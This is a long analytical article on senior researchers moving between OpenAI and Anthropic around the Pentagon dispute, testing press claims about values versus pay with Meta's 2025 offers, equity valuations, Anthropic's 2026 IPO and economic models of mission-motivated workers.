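John Schulman, an earlier head of post-training at OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August 2024, before the Pentagon deal could have been a reason. He had co-founded OpenAI and led post-training for the model behind ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *John Schulman, OpenAI co-founder and key ChatGPT developer, leaves for Anthropic*. In a note to colleagues, included in the LessWrong forum post *John Schulman leaves OpenAI for Anthropic*, he said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, and to "return to hands-on technical work".

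Schulman called his move to Anthropic a personal decision. He wrote that he was "not leaving due to lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI", whose leaders had been "very committed" to it. People could easily have taken the move as a protest, because he was about to rejoin Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI and had recently gone to Anthropic after strongly criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

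Schulman's case makes Schwarzer's explanation easier to believe. A good researcher may evidently want to give up running post-training at OpenAI, and Anthropic was an attractive place to go well before its dispute with the Pentagon. One case is too few to tell how common such moves are, but it shows that they can happen without a political crisis.

Schwarzer did not issue a denial like Schulman's, even though he posted during a much louder controversy. He may have wanted people to conclude that he left over OpenAI's deal. He may also have seen that saying the deal did not bother him would undercut Anthropic in the week it most needed support. We can therefore infer little from the missing denial about why he left.

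Schulman left Anthropic after about five months to join a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati's startup*, found that his reasons were unclear. Schulman said in his announcement that he had enjoyed the research and the people at Anthropic, but that the other opportunity was "extremely compelling". Anthropic could still offer him alignment research and hands-on work when he left. A researcher may sincerely join a company for such reasons and then leave for something more exciting, so a farewell post is not a long-term commitment.

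### Since joining Anthropic

Schwarzer became a "member of technical staff" at Anthropic, the same broad title Kalinowski had held at OpenAI. For him, the title fits what he said he wanted. He gave up a vice president's position and the leadership of a large team, which someone mainly interested in advancement would probably not have done.

He still appears to work at Anthropic. If so, he has stayed longer than Schulman did. He does not seem to have spoken publicly again about why he moved, or to have commented on the Pentagon dispute. Nothing public connects him with a particular Claude model.

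Little is public about Schwarzer's work at OpenAI, which is not especially surprising for a researcher at a frontier lab. ML Anthology's author page *Schwarzer, Max* lists 13 papers, and the most recent, from 2024, came from his internship at Apple before he joined OpenAI. His role in o1 became public because OpenAI published a list of credits, and much of what outsiders know about his later work there comes from his resignation post.

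## What did the Wall Street Journal report, and how strong was its evidence?

Meghan Bobrowsky (2026), in *Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race*, treated the departures of Kalinowski and Schwarzer as one story about hiring. She wrote it for the Wall Street Journal, and the Indian business newspaper Mint printed it under that headline on March 11. The Journal most likely published it on March 10, because she wrote that Anthropic had sued "on Monday", which was March 9, and a Mumbai paper dated March 11 goes to press while it is still March 10 in New York. The Journal's own headline was probably close to Mint's, because she discussed the story in a March 13 podcast episode titled *How the Pentagon Standoff is Shaking Up the Fight for AI Talent* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026).

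Bobrowsky made three claims, and some need much more evidence than others:

| Claim | Her wording | Evidence she gave |
|---|---|---|
| Senior people left OpenAI on principle. | "At least two high-level employees have resigned" | Kalinowski's and Schwarzer's posts on X |
| The standoff helped Anthropic compete for staff. | "a momentary advantage" | The two resignations, public goodwill, and a court brief by employees of rival labs |
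| Values often outweigh pay. | "values have frequently trumped money" | The resignations, Anthropic's founding, and Amodei's account of how few people it loses |

### The two resignations

Bobrowsky accurately reported that two senior people resigned from OpenAI after the Pentagon deal. But she described them as "citing values and principles", which combines a word from each and suggests that both had made the same protest. Only Kalinowski, who wrote about "principle", had criticized the deal. Schwarzer listed "values" after Anthropic's talent and research taste.

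Bobrowsky wrote that the two had resigned "since" OpenAI announced the deal. She went further with Kalinowski, writing that Kalinowski was quitting "over the contract", which is fair if the contract includes the way OpenAI made it. For Schwarzer, she gave only the timing, although most readers of a story about the standoff will take it as a cause. She mentioned in a clause at the end that he also wanted to return to individual research, but left out that he had been considering this "for quite some time", the part of his post that most suggests his plans were older than the deal.

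She described Kalinowski's job carefully, writing that she "oversaw hardware within OpenAI's robotics division", which agrees with the correction OpenAI issued on March 9. Other outlets were less precise about Kalinowski's objections. Fortune (2026) reported on March 7 that she had cited "the same concerns Anthropic raised". Kalinowski did raise the same subjects as Anthropic, but her main complaint was about haste.

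### The "momentary advantage"

If the standoff helped Anthropic hire, the company should have received more applications, had more offers accepted or lost fewer people. Bobrowsky could point to only one hire, Schwarzer. Kalinowski had not yet named a new employer, although her reported move to Anthropic in August makes the story more plausible in hindsight.

Most of the other evidence was about Anthropic's popularity. Claude overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store for the first time, people chalked thanks outside Anthropic's headquarters, and the singer Katy Perry posted a picture of her new Claude subscription with a heart around it. Some researchers at other labs surely felt the same way, but downloading an app is a much smaller step than changing jobs. The 37 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who supported Anthropic in court are more relevant because Anthropic would like to hire people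 like them, but Bobrowsky did not report that any of them were leaving.

At least one investor shared Bobrowsky's impression. In The Washington Post's *Anthropic’s fight with the Pentagon made Claude hugely popular*, Roy Bahat, head of the investment firm Bloomberg Beta, said, "This month, Anthropic wins the vibe check with talent." He thought the company's stance might help it keep employees and attract recruits. Like Bobrowsky, he described only a current advantage and gave no figures.

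Anthropic was already hiring successfully before the dispute. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*, which valued the company at $170 billion, cites a calculation by the venture capital firm SignalFire that Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost. The ratio was 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. It favors young companies because they are growing, so Google's low figure doesn't mean that its engineers were unhappy. Still, it was not very unusual for a researcher to join Anthropic in March 2026. Testing whether the standoff had helped Anthropic recruit would require comparing its hiring before and after February 27. Less than two weeks after the deal, there was hardly any later hiring to measure, so "momentary" was a sensible word to use.

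### Have values "frequently trumped money"?

Values trump money when someone turns down better pay on principle. Neither Kalinowski nor Schwarzer is known to have refused a larger offer. Bobrowsky did not report what OpenAI paid them, what Anthropic offered Schwarzer, or whether OpenAI tried to keep him.

Schwarzer may not have given up any money by moving. Investors valued Anthropic at about $350 billion in early March, according to The Guardian's *How AI firm Anthropic wound up in the Pentagon's crosshairs* (2026). By the summer, CRN reported, it was valued at nearly $1 trillion and preparing to go public. Equity granted at the March valuation would have almost tripled on paper, ignoring any dilution from new shares. He could not have known this when he moved, while the government was threatening Anthropic's business, and he may have left unvested OpenAI equity behind. But a researcher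 who expected Anthropic to survive had a financial reason to join as well as a moral one.

Bobrowsky based her generalization on more than these two people. She wrote that the defections "offer a reminder" of it, as if earlier cases had already established it. She cited Anthropic's founding and Meta's attempt to hire Anthropic's staff in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety and took a real risk in 2021, but they also became owners of a company now worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so it is hard to say that they chose values over money.

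The Meta episode is much better evidence than the resignations, because people had received very large offers. Amodei said that Anthropic had refused to change its pay in response and had lost only two employees to Meta, while OpenAI had lost "several dozen". He also called Anthropic's retention rate "the best in the industry". Amodei was the source for all of these claims, including the figure for OpenAI.

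Amodei was speaking in a private session at Morgan Stanley's technology conference in San Francisco. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What will our kids do?*, described an event full of investors, with Altman among the guests. Techmeme's summary of The Information's coverage, *Dario Amodei says Anthropic has a higher retention than OpenAI*, places his remarks on a Tuesday, presumably March 3, the day Hegseth signed the formal designation. Anthropic might have been about to lose billions in revenue, so Amodei had a strong reason to tell investors that his staff were loyal.

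The claim also suited Anthropic's marketing. *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, a later Journal story by Hagey, described Anthropic's internal strategy of branding itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. Amodei's figures may still be right, and Bobrowsky attributed them to him, but she quoted no response to them from Meta or OpenAI and gave no independent count.

SignalFire's data partly support him. The firm estimated retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*. Anthropic came first, but only two points ahead of DeepMind, which belongs to one of the world's largest companies and has no comparable reputation as a refuge for people worried about AI. Nolan noted that Anthropic's rivals were using very high pay and strict noncompete agreements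 to keep researchers, so high retention can have causes other than belief in a mission. Anthropic's employees also had a financial reason to stay, since its annualized revenue had recently passed $19 billion, according to AInauten's *Anthropic CEO Credits ‘Mission’ for Staff Retention*.

By August, Amodei had expressed concern that new people were coming for the money rather than the mission, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company went public. Others feared that AI would soon automate enough of their work to weaken their bargaining power, which gave them a reason to take the best offer now. This is consistent with what Amodei said in March about the people who had turned Meta down, because they joined when Anthropic was worth far less. But their example may not apply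 to everyone who has joined since.

Axios also reported that top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what a company builds, and the freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Schwarzer's wish to do hands-on research and his praise of Anthropic's research taste are similar reasons, distinct from both pay and ethics. If such reasons decided his move, he was motivated mainly by something other than money, but not by the values that divided Anthropic from the Pentagon.

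### What two cases can prove

Two cases are enough to disprove the idea that senior people at AI companies care only about money, and Kalinowski's is the stronger one. She left a senior job without naming another and apparently waited five months before starting at Anthropic. How much pay and equity she lost is not public, and with her record she could expect to find work again. But by her own account, which no one has contradicted, she accepted some loss because of how OpenAI had handled a matter of principle. Schwarzer's case doesn't show that he accepted any loss, since he went straight to another rich company.

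To check whether "frequently" is accurate, a reader would need to know how many sought-after people had to choose between a job they believed in and one that paid better, and how many took the lower pay. Bobrowsky started from two people who had left and had mentioned values or principle. That method misses anyone who disliked the Pentagon deal but stayed at OpenAI because of their equity.

Public posts are also a biased source. Few people announce that they are leaving for a bigger salary, and praising a new employer's mission is close to a convention, so counting such posts would exaggerate the importance of values. The posts also miss people who quietly turn down huge offers and stay, which biases the count in the other direction. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

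Some people would have left OpenAI that week even without the deal. SignalFire's retention figure roughly implies that a third of employees leave over two years. If so, OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees, loses around 14 people in an average week. Few of those would be as senior as Schwarzer or Kalinowski, so the estimate doesn't show whether losing both within days was unusual. A count of senior departures in the months before the deal would be more useful, but Bobrowsky did not give one.

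She did include a case that a story written only to flatter Anthropic would have omitted. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher there, had left in February, partly because the company had changed a safety policy. His departure supports her view that values influence where people work, but it also shows that they can lead people away from Anthropic.

### How others retold the story

Within days, the Journal and others began to drop Bobrowsky's caveats. In the description of its podcast episode, the Journal was more cautious about Anthropic than her article had been, writing that the company's standoff "may be giving it an edge". But it also wrote that OpenAI's deal "has resulted in" at least two resignations, whereas she had directly blamed the contract only for Kalinowski's. There was no evidence that the deal caused Schwarzer's.

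Low reposted the full text on his blog on March 13, with a shortened version above it. He cut "momentary", so that the standoff "has brought an advantage", and changed "at least two high-level employees" to "high-level employees". He also gave the numbers of people lost to Meta without saying that Amodei was the source of those figures. Anyone who read only the shortened version would have thought the evidence much firmer.

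A summary by the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva, *Confrontation with the Pentagon intensified competition among leading artificial intelligence developers* (2026), went further than Bobrowsky's report. It opened by concluding that many leading experts may care more about what a company stands for than about "hundreds of millions of dollars". Bobrowsky had mentioned offers of that size and had written that values frequently win, but she named no one who had turned down such a sum. The summary also added a "wave of dissatisfaction" inside OpenAI, which she had not reported, and called the people who left "key researchers", although Kalinowski was not a researcher.

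Nasha Niva also wrongly reported that Anthropic's success at keeping staff had forced OpenAI into "damage control". Bobrowsky had used that phrase for Altman's response to criticism of the Pentagon deal. The mistake makes the contest for talent seem more important to OpenAI's decisions than she had suggested. The summary did keep the phrase "at least two" and the mention of Sharma's departure.

*A Calculated Sacrifice or a Strategic Gamble?* (2026), an article on the website SixFinance, is of no use as evidence. It begins by copying Bobrowsky's first sentence almost word for word, then describes an $800 million Pentagon contract and hundreds of applications to Anthropic within 72 hours. The real agreement was worth up to $200 million, and no other outlet appears to have reported the applications. The site also valued Anthropic at about $18 billion, roughly a twentieth of the actual figure.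 A surge of applicants would have been good evidence for the "momentary advantage", so a reader could easily mistake the article for confirmation of Bobrowsky's claim.

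## How much money was on offer, and who turned it down?

Bobrowsky's strongest evidence that values mattered more than money came from the summer of 2025, when Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers $100 million or more to join it. According to Amodei, almost nobody at Anthropic accepted. However, those who refused kept valuable stock in Anthropic, which was worth $61.5 billion at the time and which investors valued at $1.5 trillion by November 2026.

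### What Meta offered in 2025

Meta's Llama models ranked well below its competitors', according to *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* (Field, 2025), an article in The Verge. To catch up, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new "superintelligence" lab. It then set out to recruit the lab's staff from other companies.

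Field reported total pay of $1 million to $1.4 million a year for many AI jobs. A few researchers reportedly received packages worth up to $300 million over four years, a figure Meta disputes. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million* (Burleigh, 2025) recounted press reports from June of $100 million signing bonuses. Outsiders can't check these figures because they don't have the contracts. OpenAI, which was losing people to Meta, wrote that the "eye-popping" offers went to "a handful" of researchers, so most of the people Meta approached probably never received one.

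Reporters identified some of the people involved. The table draws on Field, Jackson's *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (2025), and *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that relies on reporting by the Journal and Bloomberg.

| Person | Employer in 2025 | Reported offer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung | OpenAI | Undisclosed | Joined Meta |
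| Ruoming Pang | Apple | Hundreds of millions of dollars over several years | Joined Meta |
| Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin | Anthropic | Undisclosed | Reportedly joined Meta |
| Andrew Tulloch | Thinking Machines Lab | A package with bonuses worth $1.5 billion | Refused, then joined a few months later |
| An unnamed engineer | A startup owned by a leading AI company | A "sizable" salary package | Did not pursue it |

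Tulloch is the only person named here as refusing an offer, and he later changed his mind. He had co-founded Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's startup, and presumably owned a good deal of it, so his initial refusal may also have been a financial decision.

The unnamed engineer turned down the money mainly because of working conditions. He had heard that Meta's staff were working around the clock, suspected that his pay would depend on subjective performance ratings, and did not want to give up a healthy working life for a few hundred thousand dollars more. Other people in the industry told Field that experienced researchers want an employer who shares their values, though for some this means building AI faster rather than more safely. One estimated that at least a few hundred top researchers were already "post-money", or rich enough to retire.

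Most of the evidence for principled refusals comes from Amodei. He said on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025 that he had talked to "plenty of people" at Anthropic who had turned Meta down, including some who "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", Meta's chief executive (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He gave no names or sums, so it is impossible to tell how many refused $100 million and how many refused closer to $1 million.

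### Why a headline sum differs from money received

Salary is usually the smallest part of a senior researcher's package. Microsoft reportedly offered top engineers salaries above $400,000 and nearly $2 million in stock on joining, according to Jackson. Companies pay bonuses in cash, for signing or for staying until a certain date. They promise equity at the start but hand it over in installments, typically over four years, a process called vesting. Many also set a vesting cliff, often of one year, and anyone who leaves before then gets none of the stock.

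A hypothetical package with a headline value of $300 million might consist of $40 million in cash at signing and $260 million in stock that vests evenly over four years. A researcher who left after one year would keep the cash and $65 million of the stock. That makes $105 million, about a third of the headline value, and the contract may require the researcher to repay some of the signing bonus. Tax would reduce the sum further, and a fall in the share price would reduce the stock's value.

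Part of an offer may also replace unvested stock, which people normally forfeit when they resign. Meta's packages included compensation for this. If someone gives up $50 million in OpenAI stock to accept $300 million, the gain is $250 million. Many OpenAI employees had a lot to give up. A source told Field that the price of a unit of OpenAI equity rose from $67 in May 2023 to $210 at the end of 2024, so a $10 million grant at the first price was then worth about $31 million. Late in 2023, OpenAI had hurried to hire people while it could still offer the $67 price, because it expected the value to rise to about 2.5 times that almost immediately.

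Meta had one clear advantage because its stock traded publicly, so employees could sell shares as they vested. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale in which a company arranges for investors to buy employees' shares. OpenAI's staff had also worried that the company's policies might restrict access to their equity, and some remained distrustful after it backed down. A cautious person could reasonably prefer Meta stock to the same dollar amount of stock in either startup.

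OpenAI complained of "exploding offers" that expired within hours or restricted whether the candidate could discuss them. A researcher who turned one down may simply have been unwilling to decide that quickly.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic responded

By the start of 2026, OpenAI was offering more stock than its competitors and had paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. It also sped up vesting for new employees, and in December 2025 it dropped its vesting cliff.

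Dropping the cliff makes it safer to join a company, because a new employee who leaves or loses the job after a few months keeps some stock. But it also gives new employees less reason to stay. OpenAI evidently thought attracting people was worth this risk. The bonuses were far smaller than Meta's largest offers, and were better suited to keeping people who might have left for a moderate raise.

Altman also played down the losses, saying that "none of our best people" had accepted Meta's offers, although he conceded that a "few great people" had gone. Wei and Chung's departures are hard to regard as minor, because both had worked on reasoning models, the line of research that produced o1.

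Amodei told staff in a company-wide Slack message that Anthropic would not change its pay in response to individual offers. Anthropic assigns each new employee to a level, which sets the pay, and does not negotiate. Amodei argued on the podcast that if Zuckerberg "throws a dart at a dartboard" and hits someone's name, that person should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He called the episode "a unifying moment for the company". In an interview with Cheeky Pint, he recalled that he had also given all seven founders equal equity, against a good deal of advice.

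This policy is both principled and commercially sensible. If Anthropic had matched one $100 million offer, everyone at the same level would have had a reason to seek one. Apple, which has no comparable safety mission, also declined to match Meta's offer to Pang. That offer exceeded the pay of every Apple leader except the chief executive, so matching it would have disrupted Apple's whole pay scale.

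Anthropic refused to negotiate pay with individuals, but it could still set pay high at every level and give everyone stock that was rising fast. Shibu (2025) noted in *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* that when Amodei announced his refusal, the company was close to raising money at a $170 billion valuation. Its previous valuation was $61.5 billion, so the new one was almost three times as high. Staff who stayed were about to make a very large paper gain without any counteroffer.

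### Two losses against "several dozen"

In March 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic had lost two employees to Meta and OpenAI had lost "several dozen". Those totals exaggerate the difference because OpenAI is larger. It had about 4,500 employees in early 2026, and Anthropic had about 2,500. Anthropic therefore lost 0.8 employees per 1,000. If "several dozen" means 36 to 60 people, OpenAI lost 8 to 13 per 1,000, or 10 to 17 times Anthropic's rate.

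The comparison is rough because both companies were smaller when Meta was recruiting. Anthropic has grown very quickly, so its rate at the time was probably higher than 0.8 and the gap somewhat narrower.

The result also depends heavily on Amodei's figure for OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, reporters had counted far fewer departures. Burleigh gave at least seven and Field as many as ten. With ten, OpenAI's rate would be 2.2 per 1,000 employees, less than three times Anthropic's. Amodei spoke about eight months later and may have included people the press had missed. His figure for Anthropic matches the two departures reporters had found.

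A better measure would be the share of Meta's offers that were accepted, which only Meta knows. It may have made more offers to OpenAI's researchers, who had built the first reasoning models. OpenAI was also easier to recruit from. One source told Field that the turmoil there, including Altman's firing and return in 2023, had left people "less anchored to the institution". SignalFire had reported before Meta's campaign began that OpenAI's engineers were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reportedly lost only two people to Meta's new lab by July 2025.

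Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has the best retention rate in the industry has a different weakness. SignalFire's figure of 80% for Anthropic covers people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to Jackson. Anthropic had no revenue at the beginning of 2023, so anyone who joined before then probably believed in the company. But these people also received their stock when it was cheapest and had the most to gain by staying, so the figure doesn't show whether belief or money mattered more to them.

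### What Anthropic's stock became worth

Anthropic's value roughly quadrupled between February and November 2026. The last column of the table shows how the value of equity worth $10 million in February changed, assuming for simplicity that its owner kept the same percentage of the company.

| Date (2026) | Event | Valuation | Value of the equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $30 billion funding round | $380 billion | $10 million |
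| May | $65 billion funding round | $965 billion | $25.4 million |
| November 18 | Stock-market listing priced at $83 a share | $1.5 trillion | $39.5 million |

Anthropic's February valuation was $380 billion, including the $30 billion that investors had just put in. That is the fairer starting point, because the May valuation reported in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* also includes the new money. Some reports put Anthropic at $350 billion in early 2026, which leaves out the $30 billion. From $350 billion, $10 million grows to $27.6 million by May.

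In practice the owner's percentage shrinks, or is diluted, because a company that raises money usually creates new shares. Investors paid $65 billion in May for about 6.7% of Anthropic, which would reduce the $25.4 million to $23.7 million. New shares for employees and other investors would lower it a little more, but the equity would still have more than doubled in value in three months.

On June 1, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for an initial public offering (IPO). In November it raised $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. It had planned to sell 825 million shares, and the expected price range was $70 to $78.

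Anthropic's shares closed their first day of trading, November 19, at $97.17, up 17%, and fell 12% the next day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026). That would have left them near $85, just above the offer price. EconoTimes put the company's market value at the first close at about $1.3 trillion, less than the $1.5 trillion at the offer price, even though the shares had risen. The larger figure probably includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

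*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion at the offer price, or about $44 million each. This average is misleading for a recent hire because at least 400 early employees had more than $100 million each, and EconoTimes later put their number at about 600. If the total includes the seven founders, whose stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each, everyone else held $17.5 million on average. EconoTimes described all 5,300 employees as millionaires on paper, but an earlier projection at the same valuation had put the number of millionaires at about 4,250.

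Employees who were not founders could sell no more than 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, and another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. Schwarzer's terms are not public, but on an ordinary four-year vesting schedule with a one-year cliff, someone who joined in March 2026 would not yet have owned any of the promised stock when the company went public. Kalinowski reportedly joined in August, when the latest valuation was $965 billion. A grant at that price would have gained at most 55% by the listing, compared with almost 300% for one at the February price.

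When Schwarzer left for Anthropic, OpenAI was worth more than twice as much as Anthropic. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By the end of May, Anthropic's valuation had passed OpenAI's. OpenAI has filed confidentially to go public, but observers now expect it to list in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*. Until it lists, its employees cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange.

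Many early Anthropic employees probably did better by refusing Meta's offers than they would have by accepting, even if Meta had offered them the sums in the headlines. Anthropic's valuation grew about 24 times between the summer of 2025 and the listing. An employee who had $4.1 million of Anthropic stock when the company was worth $61.5 billion would have had $100 million in November 2026, before dilution.

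That does not prove they refused for financial reasons. Meta's offer was much safer than Anthropic stock, which could multiply by 24 but could also collapse. In July 2025 Amodei saw a 20% to 25% chance that AI models would stop improving within two years. But these researchers had unusually good information about Anthropic's prospects, and anyone who believed the company's forecasts could have turned Meta down purely out of self-interest.

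### The argument over money and mission

Axios reported, based on only one unnamed source, that Amodei was worried in August 2026 that new people were joining for the money. He does not seem to have said this in public. Many people online found it funny that an employer would be surprised that employees want to be paid.

The engineer Gergely Orosz made a more serious objection, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*. He argued that it was odd for Anthropic's chief executive to complain about what attracted people when Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other AI company, including OpenAI. The Next Web gave no pay data for this, despite its headline. At the start of the year, the Journal reported that OpenAI offered the most stock.

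Both claims could be true. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and May, so stock it had promised in February might have been worth more by August than a larger grant from OpenAI. Anthropic could then have become the best-paying employer without raising anyone's pay. Settling the matter would require comparing offers for the same job in the same month and separating the stock's value when granted from its later growth.

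Anthropic tries to screen for motivation when it hires. Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) reports that every candidate has a "culture interview" with an employee. One applicant recalled being asked to imagine that Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the interview had not always included this question, but posts on the anonymous workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were asked it in 2025, well before Amodei's reported worry.

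The situation in the question has some basis in fact. Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before going public, that it must balance their financial interests against the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects most of the board, so shareholders have less power than usual to stop a decision that would cost them money.

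The interview is a weak test of sincerity, however, because candidates can guess which answer Anthropic wants, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One Blind user admitted telling the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Rejecting people for such answers may favor well-prepared applicants over honest ones.

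Amodei's own finances also bear on this argument. He and his sister each sold about $280 million of stock in the listing, according to EconoTimes. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave each of them with about $4 billion at the offer price. If they keep the pledge, it will cost them far more than an interview answer does, but it does not bind the employees whose motives reportedly worry Amodei.

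Employees' decisions about their stock may eventually be more informative. After Anthropic reports its 2026 results, employees will be free to sell a much larger share of their stock, and those who came mainly for the money will have less reason to stay. Some will still be waiting for stock to vest, so even then a low departure rate would not prove that employees believe in the mission.

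## Why would someone accept less money to work for a company they believe in?

Someone may turn down a higher salary because they prefer the other job. Workers often accept less pay for a job with features they like, or demand more for one with features they dislike. Economists call this difference in pay a compensating differential. An employer's mission can be one of those features, so people who disapprove of it would want more money to work there. If the Pentagon deal made OpenAI less attractive to some of its staff, the company would have to pay those people more than before to keep them. How much more would depend on how strongly they felt and how rich they already were.

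### How wealth changes the price of a principle

In a simple model, a person gives each job a score by adding the satisfaction, or utility, they would get from their total wealth if they took it to the value they place on everything else about the job, including the mission, the colleagues, the hours and the research. They choose the job with the higher score.

An extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich, so economists often measure the utility of wealth by its natural logarithm, written ln. On this scale, doubling a person's wealth adds the same utility whether they start with $50,000 or $50 million.

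Suppose a researcher would end up with total wealth of $40 million at Anthropic and $100 million at Meta. The difference in utility is ln(100) − ln(40) = ln(2.5), or about 0.92. She will choose Anthropic only if everything else about the job there is worth over 0.92 more to her than everything else at Meta.

An engineer choosing between total wealth of $400,000 and $1 million faces the same threshold, because the larger sum is again 2.5 times the smaller one. But the engineer gives up $600,000, while the researcher gives up $60 million. Equally strong conviction can lead a rich person to give up a hundred times as much money, so a refusal that makes headlines need not reflect a stronger belief than an unreported one.

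The model uses total wealth, including what the person already owns. The table shows three people with different savings, each choosing between the same two offers, worth $20 million and $80 million.

| Savings | Wealth with the smaller offer | Wealth with the larger offer | How much more the rest of the job must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $80 million | 1.39 |
| $20 million | $40 million | $100 million | 0.92 |
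| $200 million | $220 million | $280 million | 0.24 |

The richest of the three needs about a sixth as much conviction as the poorest to accept less money. One person in the industry estimated in 2025 that a few hundred top researchers may already be "post-money". If so, their wealth lets them act on fairly mild preferences, including ones that have nothing to do with ethics.

The exact result depends on using a logarithm for the value of money. If each extra dollar were worth as much as the last, the researcher would need a hundred times the engineer's conviction. If the value of each extra dollar fell faster than the logarithm implies, she could need far less conviction than the engineer. Very few people choose between $40 million and $100 million, so there is little evidence about which curve fits those who do.

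The logarithm also fits people who spend money on themselves better than people who plan to give it away. For a donor, the last $10 million may do nearly as much good as the first, and refusing $60 million deprives a cause of that amount. Such a person might do more for AI safety by taking Meta's money and donating it. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) gives two reasons why donating is probably an imperfect substitute for joining an organization. Donors cannot fully control how others use their money, and people may value taking part in the work themselves.

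### What an employer gains from hiring believers

Besley and Ghatak mainly wanted to explain how an organization with a mission should pay its staff. In their model, an employer hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort makes success more likely, but the employer cannot observe that effort, so it pays a low fixed wage and a bonus for success. Workers who share the employer's mission also get satisfaction from success.

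A worker's effort in this model equals the bonus plus the satisfaction the worker gets from success, so the employer can substitute one for the other. If the worker has no good alternative, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker. A worker who cares about the project at least as much as the employer does gets no bonus.

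For example, suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker who values success at 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but works harder and succeeds 40% of the time. The employer's expected gain, before paying the fixed wage, is 0.09 with the first worker and 0.16 with the second.

Competition from other employers raises the amount a company has to pay a believer. If other employers would pay so well that an indifferent worker demands a bonus of 0.5, the believer will accept 0.3, which is still a discount of 0.2. Frontier labs are much closer to this case. Anthropic could therefore benefit from its employees' beliefs while spending over $100,000 per person per month on them, the figure reported by Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, because any discount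 it gets is relative to what other labs would pay.

The model also fits these labs less well because its workers have no savings and value every dollar equally, so the mission is worth a fixed sum to them. Someone who valued it at $200,000 would accept $200,000 less to work on it, but would never refuse an extra $60 million to work elsewhere. The logarithmic model better explains why someone would refuse a very large offer, while Besley and Ghatak's better explains why an employer would look for people who believe in its mission.

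Besley and Ghatak also treat missions as different without ranking them. An engineer who thinks the US military urgently needs good AI might accept less pay to work at OpenAI, just as someone who cares most about Anthropic's red lines might accept less to work there. Both companies would gain if people sorted themselves this way. The theory doesn't require an employer to be a nonprofit. Besley and Ghatak mention the Body Shop, a cosmetics chain that opposed animal testing, as a commercial firm it could apply to.

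People who accept lower pay for a mission take a risk, because the employer may later change the mission. Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees can protect against this "mission drift". The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board may reassure employees as well as the public. Kalinowski's complaint about governance also makes sense given this risk, because an employee who cares what a company will and won't do has reason to care how it decides, even if she can accept its latest decision.

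By the same reasoning, Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms may have cost it less than it seemed. Besley and Ghatak argue that when an outside funder makes an organization change its mission, the staff lose motivation and the work suffers. They had donors and governments in mind, but a large customer can apply similar pressure. If Anthropic had dropped its red lines, it might have had to pay some employees more to stay. The disadvantage is that staff chosen because they agree with a mission will resist changing it even when change is sensible.

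Studies of hospitals that Besley and Ghatak cite provide some support for the theory. They found that for-profit hospitals relied more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofit hospitals did. Where managed care brought more competition, nonprofits tied their top managers' pay more closely to financial results, as the model predicts when outside offers improve. Nonprofits may also use fewer bonuses because their success is harder to measure.

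### Evidence that people take less

Comparing different people's salaries is a poor way to measure compensating differentials. The most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, so freedom can appear to come with higher pay even if every scientist would give up some pay for it.

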